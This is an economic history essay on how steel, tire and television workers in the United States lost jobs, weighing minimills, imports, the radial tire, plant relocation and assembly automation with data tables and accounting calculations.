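By 1979, Jones & Laughlin had also shut the Brier Hill Works, which had 1,500 workers, and U.S. Steel had announced that it would close its mills in the area, which had about 3,500. The lawyer Staughton Lynd put permanent layoffs at the three companies' mills at about 10,000, according to the Vindicator's *Youngstown still reeling from effects of Black Monday*. Guerrieri (2017) writes that the Mahoning Valley lost 50,000 jobs within five years of the Campbell closure. But those years included a deep national recession, so the mill closures can't account for all of that loss.

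The Lykes Corporation, a New Orleans conglomerate, had owned Youngstown Sheet and Tube since 1969. Steelworkers responded to the closures by demanding a say in such decisions and even a part in controlling the mills, The New York Review of Books reported. About 200 local religious leaders formed a coalition that proposed to buy the Campbell Works and run it under worker and community ownership, according to Macmillan's *Sources for America's History*. The plan depended on federal loan guarantees, which the Carter administration refused in 1979.

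### What each side blamed

Steel executives mostly blamed imports, along with the cost of pollution controls and federal pressure to hold down prices. National leaders of the steelworkers' union agreed about imports and joined the companies in asking for protection. But the union also thought the companies had neglected their mills. When the Reagan administration limited imports in the 1980s, the union urged Congress to call on the companies to reinvest nearly all their cash flow in modernization and retraining.

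Local activists in Youngstown put more of the blame on Lykes. Lykes had borrowed heavily to buy the company, and the activists accused it of spending the mill's earnings on other things instead of new equipment. The Campbell Works was still using open-hearth furnaces in 1977, more than twenty years after the basic oxygen furnace reached North America. Workers elsewhere had similar complaints. *Concentration and Competition in Steel* quotes Ike Gittlen, a steelworker in Steelton, Pennsylvania, as saying that foremen pushed the furnaces recklessly and that maintenance was "of the patch-and-go variety".

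However, a company might reasonably have kept an old open hearth furnace that it had already paid for, even if it would never have built another. The FTC, the federal agency that enforces competition law, cited an estimate that the basic oxygen furnace never saved more than $1.10 a ton in operating costs, in 1968 dollars. When scrap was cheap, a basic oxygen furnace could cost more to run than an open hearth.

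The GAO, the audit office of Congress, listed high labor costs, inefficiently sized plants, underused capacity and restrictive government policies as the correctable problems that hurt the industry most. In 1978 the Carter administration adopted a policy closer to the executives' diagnosis when it began checking imported steel against a minimum price based on Japanese costs.

The complaint about labor costs has some support. Between 1973 and 1983, the real cost of an hour of steel labor rose 3.9 percent a year while output per hour rose only 0.5 percent, according to Blecker and colleagues. From 1984 to 1990, real labor costs fell 1.3 percent a year and output per hour rose 4.8 percent. Rising labor costs could have made American steel less competitive in the 1970s, but they can't explain why employment kept falling after those costs began to fall.

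The worst losses came after Youngstown, when steel employment fell from almost 400,000 in 1980 to 208,000 in 1985. The high interest rates that the Federal Reserve was using to bring down inflation reduced demand for cars and buildings and attracted foreign money into dollars. The dollar's real value against the currencies of steel-exporting countries rose 39 percent between 1980 and 1985, which made foreign steel much cheaper. At the low point, American mills were using about half their capacity.

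### The minimill study

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker used confidential census records of individual steel plants from 1963 to 2002. They measured total factor productivity, which compares a plant's output with all its inputs together instead of with its labor alone. Their main estimates imply roughly

log output = 0.68 × log materials + 0.27 × log labor + 0.08 × log capital + log productivity.

Total factor productivity can rise modestly while an industry loses a large share of its jobs. If a mill halves its workforce but makes the same steel with the same materials and equipment, its output per worker doubles, while its total factor productivity rises by only about 21 percent because labor has a weight of 0.27 in the calculation. Between 1972 and 2002, the steel industry's employment fell 80 percent, its shipments fell 35 percent and its total factor productivity rose 28 percent. The median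 large manufacturing industry raised its productivity by 3 percent and lost 1 percent of its jobs.

Integrated mills made most of the sheet steel, which sells for more than bars, so comparing them with minimills by sales alone would make them look more efficient than they were. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker corrected for this by using separate prices for nine product groups. They also used each plant's investment to estimate the part of its efficiency that the records don't show, because efficient plants tend to invest more and inefficient ones tend to close, which can distort a simple regression.

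With these corrections, minimills were 7.5 percent more productive than integrated mills, with a margin of error from about 4 to 12 percent. Without the correction for investment and closures, the lead was only 1.8 percent. The lead was about the same between plants with the same owner in the same year, though that estimate is much less precise. This is some evidence that the lead wasn't just due to minimills having better owners.

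Lower wages explain little of the minimills' advantage. Integrated mills paid about 6 percent more, but labor was only about a fifth of their costs, so the difference raised their total costs by about 1.2 percent. Integrated mills also had 23 percent higher sales per worker than minimills in 1963, and the two were about level by 2002. Minimills could still have used fewer hours per ton, since a ton of sheet sells for more than a ton of bar. But the 7.5 percent figure doesn't show how many jobs were saved per ton.

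Minimills started with cheap products. They made 24 percent of US hot-rolled bar in 1977, 40 percent in 1982 and 81 percent in 2002, but only about 15 percent of US sheet as late as 1997. Integrated mills that sold bars had to compete directly with minimills, and many closed. Among the 78 integrated plants operating in 1963, those that made only sheet were about 31 percentage points more likely to survive until 2002 than those that made none. After controlling for each plant's equipment and productivity, the estimate falls to 22 points and is no longer clearly different from zero.

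The plants that made sheet were also more productive on average, so closing the bar mills raised the average productivity of the remaining integrated mills. Integrated mills as a group became 24 percent more productive between 1963 and 2002, compared with 10 percent for minimills, and had caught up with them by the end. Much of this gain came from closures and from production moving to better integrated mills, so the improvement at a typical old mill was smaller than 24 percent.

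### A third or a half

In the published abstract, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attribute a third of the industry's productivity gain to minimills displacing integrated mills. *Reallocation and Technology* (2013), an earlier summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes roughly half the gain to the same cause. The summary's figure is higher mainly because it includes improvement at the minimills themselves. In their January 2013 draft, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker credited 27 percent of the gain to displacement and another 21 percent to that improvement. The summary described the total, 48 percent, as displacement alone.

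Even "a third" is a generous rounding. In the manuscript of December 2013, the estimate for displacement is 23 percent. Output moving toward more productive plants of any kind accounts for 29 percent, which may be where the third comes from. To calculate the displacement figure, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker treated the industry as one large minimill and one large integrated mill. The term they tracked simplifies to

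(minimills' market share − ½) × (minimills' productivity lead).

This term is negative while the more productive plants have less than half the market. It started at −6.6 percent in 1963 and rose by 5.1 percentage points, which is 23 percent of the industry's total gain of 22 percent. But the term also moves toward zero if the integrated mills catch up while market shares stay the same. They did catch up, so some of the 5.1 points may reflect their recovery instead of displacement. Without the correction for investment and closures, displacement accounts for only 10 percent of the gain.

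Collard-Wexler and De Loecker argue that the total effect was much larger, at 81 percent. They add the minimills' own improvement and the closures and shifts of production among integrated mills, leaving out only the improvement inside integrated plants. They therefore attribute all of those closures and shifts to minimills, although imports may have closed some of the integrated mills too.

None of these percentages, including the third of the productivity gain, is a share of the 400,000 lost jobs. The study does not estimate how many people would still have worked in steel without minimills.

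### Splitting the job losses between output and productivity

An accounting split does apply to jobs, though it can't identify causes. Between 1972 and 2002, output fell to 0.65 of its starting level and employment fell to 0.20. The share that goes with lower output is

ln(0.65) / ln(0.20) = (−0.43) / (−1.61) ≈ 27 percent.

The other 73 percent of the job loss corresponds to higher output per worker, which rose to 3.25 times its starting level. Of the 400,000 jobs lost, about 107,000 correspond to lower output and 293,000 to higher output per worker.

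The 35 percent fall in output refers to the dollar value of shipments. Steel became cheaper, so mills could ship the same number of tons and still report lower sales. Measured in tons, production fell 15 percent, from about 130 million in the 1960s to about 110 million in 2000. Collard-Wexler put the drop at roughly 20 percent in *Steel's decline was about technology, not trade* (Ben-Achour, 2016). By 2005, shipments were back at the level of the early 1960s. The table shows the split for each measure.

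| Measure of output | Fall in output | Job loss that goes with lower output | Job loss that goes with output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar shipments, 1972–2002 | 35% | 27% | 73% |
| Collard-Wexler's rough figure | 20% | 14% | 86% |
| Tons, 1960s to 2000 | 15% | 10% | 90% |
| Shipments, early 1960s to 2005 | about 0 | about 0 | about 100% |

The first three rows use an 80 percent fall in employment. Tons are the better measure of output for judging how much labor steelmaking needed, because a price cut doesn't reduce the work in a ton of steel. They are still imperfect, because a ton of sheet takes more work than a ton of bar. Rising output per worker accounts for most of the job loss in every row.

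The starting and ending years also matter. *Productivity growth craters in iron and steel mill industry* (Mandel 2016) found that, by its broader measure, productivity in iron and steel mills grew 2 percent a year in the decade to 1999 but only 0.6 percent a year in the decade to 2007. The minimill's success before 2002 is therefore weak evidence about why steelworkers lost jobs later.

### The case for imports

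Collard-Wexler and De Loecker concluded that globalization was not the main reason for steel's productivity growth or the fall in employment that came with it, although Collard-Wexler told Ben-Achour that he had expected trade to be the full explanation. Imports rose from 9.9 percent of the American steel market in 1972 to 18.0 percent in 1996, while the import share in the average manufacturing industry rose from 6.6 to 22.0 percent. Steel had unusually fast productivity growth without an unusually large increase in imports. The two economists estimated from the pattern across industries that import competition could explain at most a third of steel's productivity growth.

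If imports had stayed at 9.9 percent of the 1996 market, American mills would have sold about 10 percent more steel at home. At the same output per worker, they would have needed about 10 percent more workers for their domestic sales. By this estimate, the direct job loss from imports was small compared with the 80 percent fall in employment.

Both calculations probably understate the effect of imports. By tonnage, imports reached about 26 percent of the market in 1984, and the government then negotiated limits of about 20 percent, so the import share in later years was low partly because of those limits. Imported cars and machine tools also contain steel that isn't counted as steel imports. And a mill that closes during a surge of imports usually stays closed after the surge ends.

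The economist Gene Grossman found that steel employment was falling about 9 percent a year for reasons other than imports, but his data ended in 1983, just after a collapse. Blecker and colleagues, writing for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, extended the data to 1990 and allowed the trend to change in 1982. They found that the earlier decline was about 7 percent a year, with a further loss after 1982. They blamed the recession and the strong dollar for permanently shrinking the industry.

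Their test picks up anything that changed in 1982, as they partly acknowledge, and minimills were expanding quickly at the time. Between 1980 and 1985, production at integrated mills fell 28 percent while production at minimills rose 30 percent. Both kinds of mill faced the same dollar exchange rate and the same recession. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker also found that imports of bars and sheet rose by similar amounts, yet the mills that closed were mainly integrated bar producers. Minimills explain that pattern better than imports do.

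Still, the dollar's rise could have eliminated many jobs in those five years. Blecker and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent fall in import prices reduced steel employment by about 0.6 to 0.8 percent. If foreign mills had passed on the dollar's entire 39 percent rise, their prices in America would have fallen by 28 percent. That would account for roughly 70,000 to 90,000 of the approximately 190,000 jobs lost between 1980 and 1985. This estimate is probably too high, because foreign mills would have kept some of the gain as profit. But it suggests that trade mattered much more in the early 1980s than a comparison of 1972 with 2002 indicates.

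Imports may also have raised output per worker by forcing weaker mills to close, as they did in the furniture industry. Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, argued in 1987 that productivity was rising mainly because companies were closing their worst mills. Blecker and colleagues thought equipment mattered more. When they added capital per worker and later years to Crandall's model, the estimated effect of closing capacity fell by more than two-thirds. But capital per worker also rises when a company lays people off and keeps its machines, so this doesn't prove that new investment caused the gains.

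The iron mines that supplied the mills are a clearer example. James Schmitz found in 2005 that American and Canadian mines roughly doubled their output per hour during the 1980s, after Brazilian producers threatened to take their customers around the Great Lakes. Much of the gain came from changes in work rules, and the mines adopted no new technology comparable to the minimill. Something similar could have happened in the surviving steel mills. Their improvement accounts for the 19 percent of the industry's productivity gain that Collard-Wexler and De Loecker don't attribute to minimills.

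The evidence supports their view that imports did not cause most of the job loss over the whole period. It gives much weaker support to the claim that trade hardly mattered, especially between 1980 and 1985.

### When a competitor has the new technology

Minimills probably had little to do with the Campbell Works closing in 1977. The plant made a lot of sheet, which minimills could not yet produce, so its main rivals were newer integrated mills in the United States and abroad. An integrated bar mill that closed in 1985 is a better example of a plant that lost to minimills. Its managers could truthfully have blamed competition for the closure, because the mill had not installed a machine that took over the workers' tasks. The minimill that won the orders was hiring, as were the firms in France and Spain that bought robots.

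Minimills later also moved into sheet steel, beginning with a plant Nucor opened in Indiana in 1989. By 2020, electric furnaces made up 70 percent of American steelmaking capacity, according to Mark Millett, head of the minimill company Steel Dynamics, quoted in Fastmarkets' *EAFs to fill void left by integrated mills* (2020). He expected electric-furnace mills to take still more of the integrated mills' remaining business with car companies.

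## Rubber workers: the mixer, the radial tire and the decline of Akron

Tire workers lost jobs to machines, relocation and imports, as autoworkers and steelworkers did, but they also lost work because tires lasted longer. The average tire in 1914 was guaranteed for no more than 3,500 miles, while a radial tire of the 1970s lasted about 40,000. The industry's center was Akron, Ohio, home to Goodyear, Firestone, Goodrich and General Tire. In *Akron, Ohio*, a case study for the Brookings Institution, Ledebur and Taylor (2008) report that the city's rubber plants employed 58,000 people in 1929 and 33,000 in 1939. Akron lost these 25,000 jobs about thirty years before American car makers adopted the radial.

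### Mixing rubber by machine

Tire makers mix raw rubber with sulfur, which makes it harden when heated, and with powders that strengthen it. In the early factories, workers did this on open mills, which squeezed the rubber between pairs of heavy rollers. A millman added the powders by hand and kept cutting the sheet of rubber off the roller and folding it back in until the batch was evenly mixed. In 1916, Fernley Banbury invented a mixer that did the same job in a closed chamber, where two rotors kneaded the ingredients together. In *Labor Productivity in the Automobile Tire Industry*, a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Stern (1933) gives an example in which Banbury mixers eliminated the jobs of eight millmen, six compounders and two men who moved materials.

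Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald argue in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) that the mixer also caused the wave of tire company failures in the 1920s. In their model, an invention attracts new firms to an industry, and firms that fail to master it have to leave. They found that the mixer could explain the failures because it made larger plants more profitable, but that car sales could not. They found no later invention that raised the best plant size enough to cause another such wave.

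Sull (1999) notes in *The Dynamics of Standing Still* that estimates of the peak number of tire companies range from 178 in 1920 to 274 in 1922. Although the timing fits, it is fairly weak evidence that the mixer caused firms to fail, especially when several years separate its invention from the failures. Carree and Thurik (2000), in *The Life Cycle of the U.S. Tire Industry*, attribute the same rise and fall in the number of firms to falling unit costs and growing competition. The cord tire, a more durable design that spread in the same years, could also explain which firms survived.

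The failures did not reduce the industry's employment, whatever caused them. The number of tire factories fell from 178 in 1921 to 91 in 1929, while the number of wage earners rose from about 55,000 to 83,000. The country was in recession in 1921, but employment also grew after 1923. The surviving companies hired more people than the failed ones had let go.

### Twice the rubber in fewer hours

Stern studied six large plants that made 45 percent of the country's tires in 1922 and 60 percent in 1931. Over those nine years, their output per hour of labor rose from 11.3 to 30.7 pounds. The weight of tires they produced more than doubled, but hours worked fell by 19 percent.

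Stern found only one major change in how workers made tires. In the mid-1920s, most plants stopped building each tire over a solid core and began wrapping the layers around a flat drum and shaping the tire afterwards. In 1926 the six plants saved 5.6 million hours of labor, and growing production added back only 2.1 million. Yet output per hour rose even faster after nearly all the major plants had switched. Much of that gain came from small changes, such as a set of 20 newer drum machines that displaced 75 men and a device that replaced three men who dusted rubber by hand. Managers told Stern that the biggest factor in the latest year was motion study, in which engineers timed each movement and taught workers to skip the unnecessary ones. He counted all of this as technological displacement, so his totals include labor saved by people working faster on the machines they already had.

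Stern's estimates also depend on how we measure output. Hours at the six plants fell 41 percent between 1928 and 1931, and he attributed 71 percent of that fall to technology and the rest to lower production. He measured production by weight, and tires were getting heavier. If we count tires instead, higher output per hour accounts for only about half of the fall. The true share is probably in between, because a truck tire takes more work than a small car tire, but not necessarily in proportion to its weight.

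Stern criticized a popular method that produced much larger numbers by comparing the actual workforce with the one that current output would have required under the old technology. He quoted an 1830 pamphlet about London's water supply. Replacing the city's pipes with water carriers would have taken 800,000 people, about four times the number of able-bodied men in London. But London could never have grown so large without pipes, and the pamphlet's author thought 600 carriers would have been plenty for the smaller city.

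Stern also worried about demand. By 1931 the average tire lasted 15,000 to 20,000 miles, and drivers bought 1.4 replacement tires a year for each car, down from 3.9 in 1914. He thought the industry was "burning its candle at both ends", since each tire took less labor and each driver needed fewer tires. The price of a tire and tube had fallen from about $30.50 in 1914 to $12.07 in 1931, and he expected further cuts to increase sales very little. In Bessen's terms, the price elasticity of demand had become very low, because drivers replaced tires when they wore out and a lower price didn't make that happen sooner.

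In 1931 and 1932, several large plants adopted six-hour shifts to share the remaining work among more people. This saved jobs but severely cut weekly earnings.

### Why production left Akron

Ledebur and Taylor write that the tire companies began moving work to the nonunion West and South in the 1920s to counteract the union. But rubber workers did not found the United Rubber Workers until 1935, so the union can't explain the earliest moves. A plant in Los Angeles saved the companies the cost of shipping tires across the country to western drivers.

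Avoiding the union became a more plausible motive after 1936, when Goodyear workers in Akron held a sit-down strike over wages, hours and layoffs. In 1941, Goodyear became the last major tire company to sign a contract, according to the United Steelworkers' *Tire Bargaining History and Achievements*. Rubber wages then rose along with auto wages, which made cheaper labor elsewhere more attractive.

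But for a long time the union followed the companies. *The Eclipse of the U.S. Tire Industry* (Rajan, Volpin and Zingales, 2000) reports that the union organized all 21 of the tire plants built in the 1960s but only one of the nine built after 1970. Before 1970, therefore, moving south did little to help companies escape the union, though they may still have found lower wages or looser work rules there.

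Modern Tire Dealer's *Exodus From Akron's Sign of the Times* (1994) mentions Akron's old multi-story brick factories, its six-hour day and work rules that shortened production time even more. The six-hour day had saved jobs in the Depression, but it later became a reason to build elsewhere. In a multi-story factory, workers had to move heavy materials between floors, and the layout limited where new machines could go. In a new single-story plant, a company could arrange the machines in the order of production.

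Rajan and colleagues list 16 new plants between 1966 and 1981. Fourteen were in the South (counting Oklahoma), two in Illinois and none in Ohio. Belitsky, Lyon and colleagues (1986) report in *Technology and Its Impact on Labor in Four Industries* that by 1980 the South had more than two-thirds of American tire capacity, nearly double its share in 1970. Companies needed new machinery for radial tires during that decade, so they had to choose between an old building in Akron and a new one elsewhere. This makes it hard to separate the effect of relocation from the effect of the radial.

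### Why Americans got the radial late

The fabric cords in a bias-ply tire run diagonally from one edge to the other, in crossing layers. In a radial, the cords run straight across, and a belt, usually of steel, circles the tire under the tread. The belt keeps the tread from squirming against the road, so the tread wears much more slowly.

Factories could not easily make radials on their old equipment. Invention & Technology's *The Radial Revolution* explains that workers built a bias-ply tire on a barrel-shaped drum and gave it its final shape during curing, when heat hardens the rubber. A radial needed an extra assembly stage and went into the curing press close to its final shape, which required much greater precision. Firestone tried to save money by modifying its existing machines. The treads of the resulting tire, the Firestone 500, tended to separate, and the company recalled it in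 1978. Sull argues that Firestone did respond to the radial, but by doing more of what had worked in the past.

Michelin began selling radials in France in the late 1940s. By 1970 almost all French tires were radials, compared with about 2 percent in the United States. American companies knew the technology well, since their European subsidiaries used it.

Rajan and colleagues attribute the delay to the relationship between tire companies and car makers. Cars needed a different suspension to benefit fully from radials. Car makers did not want to redesign their cars without a reliable supply of good radials, and tire companies did not want to buy new machinery without orders. The tire companies also had little to gain, because they would pay for the machinery, the car makers would use their bargaining power to keep tire prices down, and the more profitable replacement market would shrink.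 Michelin had neither problem in France because it controlled the car maker Citroën and dominated the replacement market. Competition from Michelin then forced tire companies in neighboring countries to follow.

Goodrich tried to introduce radials in the United States in 1965, but the car makers would not adopt them. The deadlock ended when Ford chose Michelin radials for the 1970 Lincoln Continental and Michelin decided to build a plant in Nova Scotia. Radials went from less than 1 percent of the tires on new American cars in 1970 to 64 percent in 1975. This speed supports Rajan and colleagues' explanation, because it suggests that the main obstacle had been getting the tire and car industries to coordinate.

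### More labor per tire, less labor per mile

In 1970 a radial took 20 to 35 percent more labor to make than a bias-ply tire. A union official looking only at the factory floor might have expected the radial to create jobs. But drivers need a certain number of miles from their tires, so the better measure for employment is

labor per mile = labor per tire / miles per tire.

The table sets a plain bias-ply tire at 100 and uses the tire lives that Rajan and colleagues report. It includes the belted bias-ply tire, an intermediate design that made up about 85 percent of American production in 1970. The figures for this tire are based on the assumption that it took as much labor to make as a plain one.

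| Tire | Miles | Labor per tire | Labor per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-ply | 12,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Belted bias-ply | 24,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Radial | 40,000 | 120–135 | 36–41 |

Switching from plain bias-ply tires to radials cut the labor needed per mile by about 60 percent. But most American factories were switching from belted tires, and for them the cut was only 19 to 28 percent. So some of the job losses that people blame on the radial came from the switch to belted tires a few years earlier.

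The replacement market also shrank less than longer tire life alone would suggest. The economist Michael Jensen thought radials required the world's tire capacity to fall by two-thirds. American shipments of replacement car tires fell from 142 million in 1973 to 107 million in 1980, as high gasoline prices reduced driving and recessions led people to put off buying tires. By 1984, shipments were back up to 145 million, and three-quarters of those tires were radials. Over the longer run, growth in the number of cars offset much of the effect of longer tire life.

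Invention & Technology estimates that Americans would replace more than 500 million tires a year if they still used plain bias-ply tires, and reports that they discard about 275 million. Like the calculation about London's water carriers, this estimate applies an old technology to modern demand. It is more believable than that one because tires are a small part of the cost of driving, so people would probably drive almost as much with worse ones. But the difference of about 225 million tires represents sales that never happened, and American factories would not have made all of them.

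Tire companies also lost sales when domestic car production fell. Shipments of tires for new cars dropped from 56 million in 1973 to 35 million in 1980. Imports rose from 9 percent of the American tire supply in 1973 to about 16 percent in 1984, not counting tires on imported cars.

Employment in the industry fell from 137,000 in 1974 to 94,000 in 1984. Between 1973 and 1984, output fell 1.4 percent a year and output per hour rose 4.2 percent a year. In accounting terms, about a quarter of the fall in hours came from lower output and three-quarters from higher productivity. The radial contributed to both by reducing the number of tires drivers needed and by making old plants obsolete, which raised the average productivity of the rest. Of the 26 plants that closed fully or partly in those years, 21 made bias-ply tires.

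Automation in the ordinary sense explains much less of the job loss. Belitsky and colleagues found that only 10 to 20 percent of passenger radials were built at computer-controlled stations, where one or two workers could oversee the process. Robots were still experimental, and at one modern plant workers carried materials on bicycles with large baskets.

### The foreign takeovers

By 1990 foreign companies had bought every large American tire maker except Goodyear. Continental of Germany bought General Tire in 1987, Bridgestone of Japan bought Firestone in 1988, and Michelin bought the merged Uniroyal Goodrich in 1990.

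Jensen argued that managers had refused to close unneeded plants until outsiders took over. Rajan and colleagues found that the industry had already closed most of them between 1978 and 1981, before the main wave of takeovers, and that foreign buyers increased investment in the plants they acquired. Their statistical test of whether takeovers led to closures included only 13 closures, so it could easily have missed an effect. Still, the timing of the earlier closures is hard to reconcile with Jensen's view.

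They also rejected the idea that foreign owners ran factories better, because a plant's total factor productivity fell by about 25 percent after an acquisition. They argued instead that car makers were producing and selling the same models in several countries and wanted tire suppliers that could do the same. Most American tire companies had sold their foreign plants in the 1970s, while they were struggling to pay for radial production at home. Michelin and Bridgestone needed only an American base to complete their networks. An American company could not easily buy Michelin or Bridgestone, because their ownership protected them from takeovers.

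Most of the jobs Akron lost through the takeovers were office jobs. When Bridgestone bought Firestone, 1,350 people worked at Firestone's headquarters. Only about 300 of them were left by the time Bridgestone moved the headquarters to Nashville. Michelin's Akron workforce fell from 900 to 235 before the company announced that it would leave the city.

### Akron after the tire plants

Goodrich, Goodyear and Mohawk had closed tire plants in Akron by 1980, and Firestone and General Tire followed in the early 1980s. Goodyear kept its headquarters in the city and turned one of its old plants into a research center. The table shows employment over time, but the figures after 1939 cover the whole metropolitan area and include plastics.

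| Year | Jobs | Industry and area |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 58,000 | Rubber plants in Akron |
| 1939 | 33,000 | Rubber plants in Akron |
| 1980 | 26,000 | Plastics and rubber, Akron area |
| 1990 | 16,300 | Plastics and rubber, Akron area |
| 2000 | 14,400 | Plastics and rubber, Akron area |
| 2007 | 7,200 | Plastics and rubber, Akron area |

Modern Tire Dealer repeats local guesses that Akron lost 80,000 to 90,000 rubber-related jobs. That is far more than the city's rubber plants employed in 1929, so the guesses can be right only if they include wartime work, suppliers and offices.

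More than 23,500 tire workers across the country lost their jobs, at least temporarily, when plants closed between 1973 and 1983. About 39 percent of them worked in Akron or other Ohio cities. Union contracts helped some workers much more than others. From 1976, workers with 25 years of service could retire on a full pension when a plant closed, while those who didn't qualify for retirement could take a separation payment. The rubber workers had also won supplemental unemployment benefits in 1956, a year after the autoworkers, but each company had its own fund for them, and the closings emptied many of these funds.

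Workers could also ask for a job at another of their company's union plants, but only if that plant was hiring and had no laid-off workers of its own. Few people transferred this way, and the right was of little use to Akron workers because most of the new plants were nonunion. The union also won six months' notice of closings and the right to negotiate over them, which saved one plant and part of another.

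Akron's population fell from about 290,000 in 1960 to about 212,000 in the 2000s. Some of those people moved to the suburbs, which were growing before the worst tire plant closings. Manufacturing's share of jobs in the metropolitan area fell from 35 percent in 1980 to 16 percent in 2007, while employment in health care and social assistance more than doubled. The University of Akron and local companies also used the city's knowledge of rubber to develop other polymers, including plastics. Ledebur and Taylor describe this as a recovery, and for the regional economy it was. Their figures don't track individuals, so they don't show how many former tire builders found work in hospitals or laboratories, or what those jobs paid.

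### The tariffs on Chinese tires

By 2009 the industry's remaining workers were more worried about imports from China. The United Steelworkers, which had merged with the rubber workers' union in 1995, petitioned the government for protection. That September President Obama added a 35 percent tariff on Chinese tires for cars and light trucks, which fell to 30 percent in the second year and 25 percent in the third. No American tire company joined the union's petition, and some made tires in China.

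Imports from China fell sharply. Dennis Byrne, an economist and retired University of Akron professor, said in a speech while the tariffs were in force that companies were also investing more in their American plants. They had three years to become competitive before the tariffs ended, and much of the equipment they bought saved labor. "That means we're still seeing falling employment in the industry," he said, according to Ed Noga's report in the European Rubber Journal.

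Byrne's reasoning makes sense, since a temporary tariff gives a company money to invest and a deadline for cutting costs. But the report of his speech gives no figures for investment or jobs lost to the new equipment. Employment in the industry rose by about 1,200 between September 2009 and September 2011, while the economy was recovering from a recession. Gary Hufbauer and Sean Lowry of the Peterson Institute for International Economics treated this whole increase as the most jobs the tariffs could have saved.

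Later research suggests that even 1,200 was too high. The economists Sunghoon Chung, Joonhyung Lee and Thomas Osang compared the tire industry with a weighted combination of other industries that had followed a similar path before 2009. They found that the tariffs had no effect on employment or wages, and that imports from other countries completely replaced the lost Chinese imports. If so, the tariffs gave American plants little extra work, and employment would have stayed about the same even if no plant had bought labor-saving machines.

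The tariffs expired in September 2012. The union brought new trade cases against China in 2014 and against South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam in 2020.

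## Electronics workers: automated assembly and the move abroad

Between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, American television makers cut labor costs by designing sets with fewer parts, buying machines to assemble them and moving work abroad, where wages were far lower. During the same period, they were losing customers to imported sets. In *Employment lessons from the electronics industry*, Alic and Harris (1986) report that production jobs in American television manufacturing fell by half between 1971 and 1981. They worked for the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, and concluded that import competition was the primary cause. That conclusion holds up better for the years before 1976 than for the years after.

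### RCA from Camden to Ciudad Juárez

RCA made its radios in Camden, New Jersey, where it hired young women and paid them by the piece, according to Dissent's *Breaking Away*. The Camden workers unionized in the mid-1930s, and in 1940 the company opened a plant in Bloomington, Indiana. Cowie (1999), in *Capital moves*, follows RCA's assembly lines from there to Memphis in the mid-1960s and to Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. He calls the moves a seventy-year search for cheap labor. The moves overlapped a good deal, though, and Bloomington stayed open until 1998. RCA chose Memphis during a boom in color television, when it wanted a modern plant as well as cheaper workers.

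The Memphis plant began assembling television sets in March 1966. David Ciscel and Tom Collins, who interviewed former employees for Southern Exposure, report that it offered line workers $2.25 an hour, at least 30 cents more than most nonunion shops in the city. Women who had worked as domestic servants could raise their pay by more than a dollar an hour. The workforce grew to about 4,000 people, most of them women. In August 1967 the plant was making nearly 125,000 sets a month, two-thirds of them black-and-white.

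Then the color boom faded. In October 1969 RCA laid off 600 people and limited Memphis to black-and-white sets, and from early 1970 it also imported black-and-white sets from its own plant in Taiwan. Production in Memphis ended in December 1970. RCA said it was concentrating production in Indiana, while the union said the work had gone to Taiwan. Both were probably partly right. Many people in Memphis blamed the workers for the closure. The plant had high absenteeism and produced tens of thousands of defective sets in its early years, but by 1969 it was profitable and producing faster than the Bloomington plant.

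RCA laid off more than 2,000 people in Bloomington in 1968, mostly young women, according to the local wiki Bloomingpedia. Its plant there later became the largest color television assembly plant in the world, according to Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Thomson Consumer Electronics*. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 and sold the television business to the French company Thomson two years later. Thomson closed the plant in April 1998 and moved its production to Juárez, where RCA had run a small plant since the late 1960s.

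### Fewer parts, and machines to insert them

Workers assembled early televisions largely by hand. They pushed the wire leads of each resistor or capacitor through a circuit board, soldered them, plugged in the vacuum tubes, and tested and adjusted the set. Transistors replaced the tubes during the 1970s, and integrated circuits combined many transistors on one chip. Alic and Harris report that a Panasonic color set had 1,023 components in 1972 and 488 in 1976. With fewer components, workers had fewer parts to insert and fewer faults to find and repair.

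Manufacturers often automated component insertion during the same redesign. Machines could easily insert parts with one wire at each end, but workers kept inserting integrated circuits by hand for longer because the circuits had rows of short legs. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Manufacturing* (1983), machines did 50 to 80 percent of component insertion in Japanese television factories by 1976 or 1977.

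American companies redesigned their sets quickly too. Only 6 percent of the color sets made in the United States in 1970 used transistors throughout, but nearly all did by 1976. The change also eliminated jobs at vacuum tube factories, and few of those workers found work making chips.

### Hours per set

If redesign and automation were the main reason for job losses, labor hours per set should have fallen sharply in these years. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Television Receivers, Color and Monochrome, Assembled or Not Assembled* (1977) gives the hours production workers spent on televisions and the number of sets they built. The last column of the table assumes that a color set took twice as much work as a black-and-white one, because the raw average doesn't account for the shift toward color.

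| Period | Sets built | Color share | Hours per set | Hours per color set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 8.6 million | 63% | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| 1973 | 11.0 million | 71% | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 1975 | 6.9 million | 78% | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| January–September 1976 | 5.8 million | 79% | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Even with the allowance for color, labor per set fell by only about a sixth in five years. Some of that reduction came from moving work abroad. Imports of tuners and other television subassemblies rose from $53 million in 1968 to $491 million in 1976, and a factory that buys finished tuners doesn't need workers to build them.

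Labor per set fell much faster afterwards. Alic and Harris put output at 560 color sets per production worker in 1981, or about three hours per set if each person worked 1,750 hours a year. Their 1971 figure of 150 seems to be a mistake, because it omits the black-and-white sets that the same workers built. American factories employed 36,694 production workers that year and made 5.4 million color sets, about 150 per worker, but they also made 3.2 million black-and-white sets. Counting both kinds, output was about 234 sets per worker, so it rose about 2.4 times by 1981, not almost fourfold.

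### Imports and the tariff rules

Imports mattered most in the late 1960s. The U.S. Tariff Commission's *Television Receivers* (1971) reports that American manufacturers shipped 11.7 million sets in 1966 and 7.8 million in 1970, while imports rose from 1.5 million to 4.5 million. If imports had kept their 1966 share of the smaller 1970 market, American factories would have sold about 3.1 million more sets, which is 80 percent of the fall in their shipments. If we apply the 1970 import share to the 1966 market instead, imports account for 85 percent of the fall. By the same calculations, imports accounted for a fifth to a third of the fall for cars between 1978 and 1982.

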